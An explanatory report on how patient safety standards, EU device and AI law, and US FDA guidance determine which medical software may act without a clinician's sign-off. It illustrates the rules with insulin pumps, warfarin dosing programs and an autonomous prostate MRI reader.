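# How patient safety standards limit what medical AI may do without a clinician's approval

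## How medicine guards against error and who may decide

Patient safety standards are the laws, hospital rules and professional practices that keep medical treatment from injuring patients. Most were developed in response to human error. The standards now also determine what software may do without a person's approval, which varies by product. Some insulin pumps repeatedly measure a patient's blood sugar, calculate a dose and deliver it, with no clinician approving the individual doses. When a hospital program recommends a chemotherapy dose, a doctor makes the decision.

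Sign-off means a licensed clinician's approval of one specific decision before it takes effect. The pump is an autonomous system because its output takes effect for a patient without sign-off on that case. The hospital program is decision support because it only gives a clinician information or a recommendation. In principle, the more harm an error could do, the greater the need for sign-off. This principle is older than the software and comes from a long debate about how to define medical error.

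### Error as a fault of systems

*To Err Is Human* (2000) was the turning point for patient safety in the United States. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body on health policy, released the report in November 1999. It defines an error as the failure of a planned action to go as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness, and only some adverse events involve an error. For example, a death from pneumonia that a patient caught after surgery is an adverse event even if the staff did everything right, but it is a preventable one, caused by error, if the patient caught the infection because staff washed their hands badly.

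The institute argued that blaming a person for an error does little to stop others from repeating it. Staff remain responsible for what they do, but the larger gains come from redesigning the work so that errors are harder to make and easier to catch. Its model was aviation, which had pursued safety by design since the Second World War. The institute wanted errors in health care to fall by half within five years.

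The public mostly heard the death toll, which the Institute of Medicine put at 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. The institute scaled up two studies of hospital records, one from New York and one from Colorado and Utah, to the 33.6 million US admissions of 1997. The upper figure can be reproduced from the New York study, in which 3.7 percent of hospital stays involved an adverse event, equivalent to about 1.24 million events nationwide. Of those, 13.6 percent ended in death, or about 169,000. If 58 percent of these deaths were preventable, the share the institute gives for New York's adverse events in general, the result is 98,000. The lower figure comes from Colorado and Utah, where adverse events were less common and 6.6 percent of them ended in death.

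The last step is the weakest because a reviewer must judge from a chart whether better care would have saved the patient. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of the institute's sources, found good support for the rate of adverse events and the least support for the number of preventable deaths. Hayward and Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors rated 6 percent of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, a rate similar to that in earlier studies, but they did not all agree. Hayward and Hofer also estimated that only 0.5 percent of the patients would have survived intact for three months with optimal care, and newspapers turned this into a national toll of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths.

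In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001), the safety researcher Lucian Leape scathingly pointed out that the 0.5 percent came from judgements about seven patients in an unrepresentative sample. He also objected that an error matters even when the patient was dying anyway, because errors are studied to protect the next patient. Leape had worked on the New York study and sat on the institute's committee, so he was partly defending his own work. But his argument about the next patient holds whatever the true number is.

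Later estimates have been both higher and lower. Makary and Daniel estimated more than 250,000 deaths a year, but AHRQ PSNet's *Medical error* (2016), a summary from a US government health agency's patient safety service, notes that they extrapolated from studies with differing methods and ran no formal meta-analysis. Shojania and Dixon-Woods raised a similar objection, which AHRQ PSNet's *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2017) summarises. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) gives a sounder, lower figure. It pooled eight studies covering 12,503 hospital deaths and put the preventable share at 3.1 percent, or about 22,000 deaths a year in the United States.

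Nonfatal injury remains common. For *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), nurses and physicians reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found an adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions and a preventable one in 6.8 percent. Drugs caused 39 percent of the adverse events, more than any other source.

### One prescription, from order to bedside

Within a few years, the idea that bad systems cause most errors had become "a mantra in health care", according to the retrospective *Five Years After to Err is Human*. For drugs, this means that several people and machines check the same treatment at different points, and each may catch what the others missed.

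When an oncologist in an American hospital signs an order for intravenous chemotherapy, the signature is the sign-off that commits the hospital to giving a particular patient a particular drug at a particular dose. The federal hospital regulation *42 CFR 482.23* allows practitioners outside a core group to order drugs only as far as state law, hospital policy and the medical staff's bylaws permit. It also permits standing orders, which are instructions that a hospital sets up in advance for a type of case. So even before AI, some patients received drugs under a general rule rather than a new decision about their case.

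Software may check a drug order against the patient's recorded allergies. The order then goes to the pharmacy, where the Code of Federal Regulations (*42 CFR 482.25*, 2020) requires a pharmacist to supervise all compounding, packaging and dispensing. The pharmacist recalculates the dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. Hospitals keep other drugs in locked cabinets on the ward. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code*, for instance, requires these cabinets to record which drugs they supplied and for which patient, and allows only nurses, physicians, pharmacists and other designated professionals to remove drugs.

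At the bedside, a nurse scans barcodes to match the drug to the patient, checks the pump settings and gives the infusion. By this point, the oncologist has taken responsibility for choosing the treatment, the pharmacist for the dose and the product, and the nurse for confirming that the right patient receives it. Only the oncologist decides to treat, but the pharmacist and the nurse can withhold the drug and query the order.

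Some drugs get more checking than others. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, keeps a list of high-alert medications, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when used in error. They include insulin and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. Errors with these drugs may be no more common than with others, but the consequences are worse, according to ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024). ISMP draws on experience as well as pharmacology to compile the list. It added injections of tranexamic acid after a survey, error reports and expert review, according to AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024). Each hospital then decides which drugs need special safeguards, such as restricted access or automated alerts.

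One safeguard is the independent double check, which ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* defines as two people separately checking the same parts of the work without knowing each other's result. For the chemotherapy order, the nurse recalculates the dose from scratch before looking at what the pharmacist supplied. Holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains five units of insulin does not qualify, because the colleague hears the expected answer before checking.

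Even a proper double check can miss errors, and this limitation matters for AI. Double checks work best on one person's mental slip, such as a miscalculation, because a second person will seldom make the same one. They work less well when the surroundings cause the error, since a confusing label can mislead the second person too. Checkers also defer to senior colleagues, trust people they know, or assume that someone else will catch the mistake. In the studies that ISMP cites, detection rates for double checks range from 15 to 100 percent. ISMP therefore advises against double-checking every high-alert drug. It recommends a few checks at the most vulnerable points, and prefers a barcode scanner to a second person for confirming the right drug, dose and patient.

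Hospitals are supposed to learn from whatever got past these checks through incident reporting, but it works poorly. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), traced known cases of harm among hospitalised Medicare patients and found that hospitals had missed half of them, often because staff did not regard the event as harm. That was still an improvement on HHS OIG's 2012 figure of 86 percent. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. Reporting to the authorities is also patchy. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 recorded events in its sample that the rules required them to report.

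### Who may treat, and what may be sold

Medical AI is subject to both licensing law, which determines which people may diagnose and prescribe, and device law, which determines which products a company may sell. In the United States, licensing law belongs mainly to the states. State boards license doctors and can discipline them, and state scope-of-practice rules limit what nurses and pharmacists may do. Under device law, regulators assign a device a risk class based on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for. The risk class determines how much evidence and outside review the device needs. The American device regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

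A medical licence requires years of training and covers situations that no examiner foresaw, whereas permission to sell a device covers only a stated use. Neither can replace the other. A company may lawfully sell a program that is not allowed to prescribe, and a doctor's licence does not make it legal to market an unauthorised device.

The FDA evaluates the tool and the state board oversees its user, which works well enough while a clinician makes the final decision. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on autonomous prescribing, shows that FDA draft guidance from January 2025 still assumes this arrangement. The guidance allows for a range of decision-making roles for AI, but on the assumption that a human will interpret the output and decide. Software that prescribes by itself does not fit that assumption. The paper discusses two attempts to accommodate such software, a US congressional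 bill (H.R. 238) and a pilot in Utah. Both raise the question of who is responsible for a bad prescription when no clinician made the decision.

Research offers little guidance here. *The Clinician's Veto* cites a 2023 review of AI for medication in primary care that found only systems in assistive roles. Of those studies, 71 percent reported fewer preventable errors. That is encouraging for decision support, but it doesn't show how the same software would perform without a clinician's oversight.

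### Forms of oversight and levels of autonomy

A hospital or regulator that permits a medical AI system can choose among four levels of clinician oversight. Under sign-off, nothing happens until a clinician approves the case. Under supervision with power to stop, the system acts while a clinician watches, and its decision stands unless someone intervenes. Under retrospective review, a clinician checks every case or a sample after the decisions have taken effect, which may be too late for the patient concerned but can protect later ones. At the fourth level, no clinician checks the system's decisions.

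An autonomous system may also use escalation, handing a case to a clinician when a rule or its own uncertainty indicates that it should not decide. Escalation saves clinicians' time, but the system then determines which of its decisions a clinician sees, and no one reviews an error that it makes with high confidence. This is a concern with large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can converse, summarise records and recommend treatment. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, report that such models can sound certain when their recommendations are wrong. They would rather have a system that is 99 percent accurate on a fifth of its tasks and defers on the rest than one that is 80 percent accurate on four fifths of them, because with the second nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

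Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy, which differ on when a clinician must sign off. Ye and colleagues require sign-off at every level. At their lowest level, the AI only explains medical facts, and at their highest, an agent drafts an order and queues it for a clinician, though they expect later systems to carry out low-risk steps that someone has approved in advance. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) have clinicians confirm or review the output at the first two levels, but at the third the agent runs a whole workflow and escalates exceptions. They judged that no current medical agent fully reached the third level. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a six-step scale, from no AI to no human involvement.

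Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a system should earn each level of autonomy. It starts by flagging problems, then makes recommendations that a human reviews. It acts directly only in narrow uses, after convincing evidence of safe behaviour, and still under supervision. This is similar to how hospitals train junior doctors, and it has the advantage of basing permission on the system's record.

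None of these scales has become standard, and their labels are hard to apply consistently. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 8,532 registered studies and found 184 trials of semi-autonomous systems by one method and 6 by another. It attributes the difference to inconsistent labelling in the source data and considers the larger number more reliable.

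A scale also describes only what the clinician is supposed to do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sign-off encourages this bias because the clinician usually sees the recommendation before forming a view, like the colleague who hears "five units" before looking at the syringe. By ISMP's standard, that is not an independent check. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) warn in *AI and Human Oversight* that a clinician in the loop can also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that began inside an opaque system.

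### Four properties of a decision

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching oversight to risk, with active human involvement where the risk is medium or high and monitoring where it is low. Medicine does not follow that rule consistently. Insulin is on ISMP's list of high-alert medications, yet pumps deliver it without a clinician's sign-off. The list is based on severity of harm, one of four properties that recur wherever medicine has let software act or restricted it.

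Whether a mistake can be reversed also matters. Sugar can correct low blood sugar if someone catches it in time, but nobody can take back a chemotherapy infusion. When a mistake is permanent, the check has to come before the act, because a later review or a stop button does little to help a patient who has already had the dose.

An error can be reversed only after someone detects it, so the speed of detection also matters. A glucose sensor can reveal a bad insulin dose while there is time to respond. If software misses a cancer on a scan, the cancer may stay hidden for months or years, and the reassured patient has no reason to come back. Hospitals cannot rely on ordinary reporting to detect such errors sooner, because they miss half of the harm on their own wards.

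The fourth property is what happens to the patient if nobody acts. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review can slow decisions in emergencies, but it can also delay routine care. A person with diabetes may need insulin adjusted at three in the morning, when no clinician is watching, and a person whose repeat prescription runs out before someone signs the renewal goes without the drug. Giving a surgeon another day to review a planned operation usually does little harm.

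## How European law grades the risk of medical software

A company that wants to sell medical software in the European Union first determines the product's risk class itself. It writes down the intended purpose and applies the classification rules in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main device law, to place the software in class I, IIa, IIb or III, with III the highest risk. Requirements become stricter as the class rises, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains. The company mostly vouches for class I software itself, but for software in class IIa or above it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

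A product's class does not determine whether a clinician must approve what it does. A class III device may run without sign-off, while the instructions for a class IIa program may require a doctor to confirm every output. But a clinician's presence can lower the class.

### Working out what could go wrong

Most medical device manufacturers manage risk by following the international standard ISO 14971. The standard would apply, for example, to a program that helps dose warfarin, an anticoagulant that patients often take for years. Doctors adjust the dose according to the INR, a blood-test result that rises as the blood clots more slowly. The target for most patients is between 2 and 3. An INR above that range raises the risk of bleeding, and one below it raises the risk of a clot or a stroke.

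The manufacturer first describes how people will use the program, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then lists the hazards. For example, the program might read an INR of 3.1 as 1.3 and recommend more warfarin to a patient who needs less. If the patient takes the extra tablets, a vessel in the brain could bleed.

Next, the manufacturer estimates the risk, which ISO 14971 defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. If the program misreads one result in 10,000, and one in 50 of the affected patients has a serious bleed, the risk is one serious bleed per 500,000 results.

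The chance that software will fail is hard to estimate. A metal part wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a programming fault produces the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. A companion standard, IEC 62304, therefore requires manufacturers to set the software's safety class by assuming that it will fail and considering what would follow. The chance of failure is somewhat easier to estimate for machine learning, because a company can measure a model's error rate on test cases, but that rate holds only for patients like those in the test.

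The manufacturer then compares each risk with limits it set in advance, since ISO 14971 contains no universal threshold, and reduces the risks that are too high. The standard ranks three ways to reduce them. The first is safe design, such as a program that cannot raise a dose by more than a fixed percentage. The second is protective measures, such as an alarm when a new INR differs sharply from the last one. The last and weakest is warnings and training, which includes a line in the manual telling the doctor to check every dose.

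Finally, the manufacturer judges whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and checks that the safeguards have not created new hazards. For example, staff may learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The manufacturer also keeps collecting data after sale.

### The international grid

ISO 14971 produces a detailed file on one product, but regulators also need a grade they can compare across products. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a grid for software that is a medical device in its own right. The grid grades software by the patient's condition and by what the software contributes to the decision, with Category IV as the highest grade.

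| Patient's condition | Informs the decision | Drives the decision | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. In a serious condition, accurate treatment is still very important, but the user usually has enough time to notice a wrong recommendation. Software informs a decision when it sets out options or gathers relevant information. It drives the decision when it guides the next step, for example by sorting patients according to urgency. It treats or diagnoses when its result leads to action immediately or soon afterwards.

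The grid also accounts for who uses the software. If lay people use it for a serious condition without a specialist's support, the IMDRF says to grade the condition as critical, which raises the software's category by one step even if the code is identical.

Later IMDRF documents built on the grid. A 2017 document used the categories to decide how much clinical evidence a product needs and how important independent review of that evidence is. A 2025 document covers all device software, including the code inside a pump. It calls for a fuller product description, such as who uses the output and where it enters the clinical workflow, but contains no new grid.

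### Rules 11 and 22

Rule 11 of the MDR covers software in general, and Rule 22 covers treatment devices that also make the measurements that the treatment depends on.

| Rule | What the product does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| 11 | The same, where the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
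| 11 | The same, where the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration | III |
| 11 | Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
| 11 | Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| 11 | Any other medical device software | I |
| 22 | Treats the patient, with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment | III |

Where several rules fit, the strictest one applies. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators in the top class, so a pump that measures glucose and doses insulin by itself belongs there too. A company may sell such a device if it meets the strictest requirements.

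Rule 11 covers how severe the harm could be and whether it can be reversed. It doesn't cover the other two properties that matter when software is allowed to act in medicine, which are how soon anyone would notice an error and what happens to the patient if nobody acts.

Rule 11 also omits the IMDRF's distinction between informing and driving a decision. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, restores it in its guidance on the MDR, which assigns a class to each cell of the grid. For a critical condition, software that informs a decision is class IIa, software that drives one is IIb, and software that treats or diagnoses is III. For a serious condition, software that informs or drives a decision is IIa, and software that treats or diagnoses is IIb. For a non-serious condition, all three types are IIa. The guidance is not binding, so the same product could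 be classified in two different ways.

### One warfarin program, three grades

Imagine three versions of the warfarin program. The first displays the part of a guideline that fits the patient's latest INR. The second recommends a dose, which a doctor approves or changes. The third sets the dose and sends it to the patient without sign-off. (A program that shows everyone the same guideline works like a textbook and is probably not a medical device at all.)

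The patient's condition is arguably either "serious" or "critical". "Serious" probably fits someone with a stable heart-rhythm disorder, because the next blood test may reveal a wrong dose in time. "Critical" is the better description for a patient with a mechanical heart valve and an INR far out of range. Where the table gives two grades, the lower one is for the serious condition.

| Version | IMDRF category | EU class under the guidance | EU class on Rule 11's bare wording |
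|---|---|---|---|
| Displays a guideline | I or II | IIa | III |
| Recommends a dose | II or III | IIa or IIb | III |
| Sets the dose | III or IV | IIb or III | III |

Read literally, the wording puts all three versions in class III, because a decision about warfarin can be fatal no matter who makes it. Rule 22 probably doesn't apply even to the version that sets the dose, since the program doesn't dispense the tablets. It would apply to a machine that measured clotting and automatically adjusted an infusion of heparin, a faster-acting anticoagulant.

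Under the grid and the guidance, the version of a program that recommends a dose gets a lower grade than the version that sets it, even though both may run the same code and make the same mistakes. The only difference is that a doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the lower grade is justified only if the doctor catches a good share of the errors.

Suppose the program proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases. If doctors catch nine in ten of these errors, one patient in 10,000 receives a dangerous dose. Staff double checks reviewed by ISMP caught as few as 15 percent of errors. At that rate, 8.5 patients in 10,000 would receive a dangerous dose, close to the ten who would with no doctor involved. The program's grade is the same in both cases. Neither the grid nor the guidance requires anyone to measure how many errors the doctor catches, and studies that have measured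 this have found mixed results. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that oversight is meaningful only if the person overseeing the machine is competent and independent enough to disagree with it.

The company also writes the intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe its product as software that only makes recommendations, which is cheaper to bring to market than software that acts alone. ISO 14971 partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee a busy doctor approving every dose without reading it. A company that took this requirement seriously would test its program with the doctors who use it and count the errors that reach the patient.

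### What the AI Act adds

The MDR requires safety mechanisms in software but does not specifically require human oversight. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds that requirement for high-risk systems. Medical AI counts as high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it, which includes classes IIa, IIb and III.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The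 EU AI Act*, 2026). The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a European study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

Neither article requires sign-off for medical AI. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar requirement for a diagnosis or a drug dose.

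*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies both laws to software that reads MRI scans for prostate cancer. When the software rules out significant cancer with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. It sends uncertain negatives and likely cancers to a radiologist. Shojaei and colleagues put the software in class III and treat it as high-risk under the AI Act. Their study is a legal analysis of a hypothetical hospital service, modelled on a system from an international research competition, and did not test the software.

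Shojaei and colleagues found that "human oversight" can mean either verifying the software's outputs or making sure that the system as a whole works properly. The software would lose most of its value if a radiologist had to verify every output, so they prefer to match oversight to how autonomous the software is meant to be. They consider it unnecessary to review every scan if the software has proved about as good as expert radiologists at detecting cancer and its all-clears are as reliable as theirs.

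Several people would then share oversight. Radiologists would reread a random sample of the cleared scans. Scanner operators would flag poor images, and any user could override the software and send a case to a radiologist. Urologists and pathologists would report cancers found later. The hospital would log each output with the software's version, its confidence and any override. A single missed cancer would count as an incident, and a cluster of them as a suspected serious incident. The manufacturer would have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if a patient died. If the misses came from one scanner setting, the hospital might have to stop automatic clearance for those scans until the manufacturer fixed the fault.

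This is a reasonable reading of Article 14, but much depends on the size of the sample, which neither the law nor Shojaei and colleagues specify. Suppose the software clears 1,000 patients a year and misses ten cancers. If a radiologist rereads 5 percent of the scans, or 50, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of the ten is among them. The hospital would then depend mostly on urologists and pathologists to find the missed cancers, which may have been growing for years by then. A larger sample would find more of them sooner, but it would take up time the software was supposed to save radiologists.

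### Where the law stands in December 2026

No maker of medical devices has to comply with Article 14 yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and postponed the high-risk duties. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include Articles 14 and 26. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that triage emergency patients. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards for companies to follow.

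The Act's duties may be narrower by the time they take effect. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations and left medical devices where they were. But according to Orrick, it also allows the European Commission to limit the Act wherever a product's own law has equivalent AI requirements. The MDR has no equivalent requirement for human oversight.

A second reform, a revision of the device rules that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, would go further by limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several member states support this, and some of them also want broader powers to write AI requirements into device law. Those powers could be used to add an equivalent of Article 14's oversight requirement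 to the device rules. If the EU limits the AI Act without adding one, a hospital could run software like the prostate reader with no specific legal duty to oversee it.

The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to match the IMDRF's categories and to avoid putting software with little effect on patients in high risk classes. Al Khayat acknowledged that it was hard to "take a matrix and try to turn it into words". COCIR, an industry association, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are still too open to interpretation.

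Lawyers and regulatory specialists disagree about the effect. A speaker at a conference covered by RAPS said that software would start in class I and move up only if it met certain exceptions, whereas most of it is now in class IIa or above. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says that almost all medical software would still be at least IIa. The effect depends on how broadly regulators interpret the exceptions. Software that drops to class I would no longer need review by a notified body, so it would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act by that route and could also lose the Act's requirement for human oversight.

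The revision is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 8 December 2026, as Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and in June the full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a single text. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association has a financial interest in such checks, but the Commission does intend to reduce the role of notified bodies. Until a new law applies, manufacturers must use the present Rule 11.

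### Scales that clinicians and researchers proposed

In 2026 several groups of clinicians and researchers published their own risk scales. These have no legal force, but unlike the MDR's classes, they link a task's risk directly to the oversight it needs.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades tasks by how severe and direct the harm from an error could be. R0 covers administration, such as scheduling, and R1 covers information given to patients. R2 covers decision support, where errors can affect diagnosis or treatment "even under clinician sign-off". R3 covers direct or time-critical actions that could cause immediate harm. The worst plausible harm in a task's workflow determines its tier, and a separate scale describes how autonomous the system is. Xu and colleagues found no fully autonomous system among those they reviewed, but they reviewed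 agents built on large language models, not devices such as insulin pumps.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical AI tasks into green, yellow and red. Green tasks, such as drafting a leaflet or summarising a chart for a clinician, need only ordinary professional review. Yellow tasks, such as risk alerts and treatment suggestions, require human review of the output, testing at the hospital concerned and a record that others can audit. Clinicians should avoid using AI for red tasks, such as autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, unless there is formal evidence and clear accountability. The red group also includes any tool that makes clinicians liable without giving them real control, a concern that Rule 11 does not address.

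Warfarin software is rated similarly on both scales. A program that recommends a dose is R2 or yellow, and one that sets the dose is R3 or red. The scales differ on a chatbot that gives patients health information with no clinician involved. Xu and colleagues would put it in R1, their second-lowest tier, as long as its answers did not directly drive clinical decisions. Abdelqader and colleagues allow AI to draft such material for a professional to review, but they oppose letting it reassure patients without meaningful clinical oversight. Their colours, like the IMDRF grid, already account for the clinician's presence. Xu and colleagues rate harm and autonomy separately, which makes it easier to see how much a system's safety depends on someone checking it.

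Scales for particular specialties can be stricter. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* puts drug dosing, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions in its highest tier, and discourages using language models for any of them outside supervised research or pilots. In intensive care, an error can do permanent harm before anyone has time to correct it. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review with three tiers, requires sign-off and ISO 14971 risk management even for drafts in its middle tier. These scales have little basis in practice, since 89 percent of the studies the review covered used benchmarks or simulations.

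*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* proposes that the risk grade should change with the patient's condition. Software may normally book a follow-up visit by itself, but the same booking becomes riskier if the patient's blood pressure has recently been low or a blood test suggests failing kidneys. A human always decides whether to start a drug or adjust its dose. An MDR class cannot vary with the patient because it is set for the product and its intended purpose before any patient uses it.

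## Where US law separates advice from a medical device

In the United States, software that advises clinicians may not count as a medical device, provided it shows them the reasons for its advice. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Leaving the final decision to a clinician can take a program out of FDA review entirely, whereas in Europe it can lower the program's risk class.

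### The four criteria

To qualify for the exemption, decision support must meet all four of the Act's criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern from a sensor, such as a heart-rhythm trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
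4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. Likewise, a program may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan it describes.

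The fourth criterion matters most in determining how far a clinician can be trusted to act as the safeguard. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on the exemption, recommends that a company describe in plain language how its algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant details and flag missing or corrupted data. These recommendations apply to proprietary and highly complex software too.

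Two of the FDA's examples show how this criterion can determine whether a program falls under FDA oversight. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by comparing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches, so it is a device, even though depression treatments are usually less dangerous than chemotherapy.

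The four criteria do not cover how badly an error could hurt the patient. Severity matters only under a separate provision of the Act, which lets the FDA bring exempt software back under device law by formal order if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

### What changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from September 2022, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. A program that gave a doctor a list of treatment options could qualify, but one that named a single treatment or calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease could not. The FDA considered such outputs too specific to count as recommendations.

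On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position. A program may now give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Such a program is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for it, a policy known as enforcement discretion. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

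The FDA also changed its reason for treating software that supports time-critical decisions as a device. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion. Under the new guidance, it fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The new reasoning is clearer, since it ties the exemption to whether anyone has time to check. The FDA replaced the guidance on 29 January solely to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

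The guidance offers little to developers of tools for patients. It confirms that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, refers developers to older policies and says more examples will follow. Under separate guidance, some low-risk wellness products are exempt from device rules and may even suggest seeing a health professional. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) asks the FDA to clarify or drop that permission. It points out that the product may not call a reading abnormal or name the suspected problem, which leaves both patient and doctor unsure what to do with the suggestion.

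### The FDA's examples

The FDA's guidance includes dozens of examples, and some of them differ in only one or two respects.

| Outside FDA enforcement | Device under FDA oversight | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Gives a specific instruction in an emergency |
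| Uses laboratory glucose results to list next steps for a patient with pre-diabetes | Checks glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes and alerts a professional to low blood sugar | Analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision |
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulatory events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Leaves too little time for review |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | May require immediate treatment |

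The clearest dosing example is a program that helps a person with diabetes calculate a mealtime insulin dose from their food, blood glucose and planned exercise. The FDA classes it as a device because the user is a patient and the decision is urgent. This classification does not require a clinician to approve each dose. The FDA oversees the calculator because no professional can check its answers.

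US law would treat the warfarin program from the European comparison differently. The version that displays a guideline to a doctor would probably be exempt. So would the version that recommends a dose, if it listed several reasonable doses and explained them. If only one dose were appropriate, the program could recommend that dose alone under the FDA's enforcement discretion. In the EU, the same program would be at least class IIa and need assessment by a notified body.

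A program that analysed a series of INRs might fail the first criterion, because the FDA treats repeated heart-damage tests over 24 hours as a pattern. However, the guidance says that intermittent measurements generally do not form a pattern. The company would also have to exclude emergencies, such as active bleeding, from the program's intended purpose. The version that sends a dose directly to the patient would be a device under any interpretation.

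### Device classes and the De Novo route

Software that falls under device law needs a risk class. The FDA assigns classes by type of device, so a company looks for the type that matches its product's intended purpose. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, summarises the classes as low risk (I), moderate risk (II) and high risk (III).

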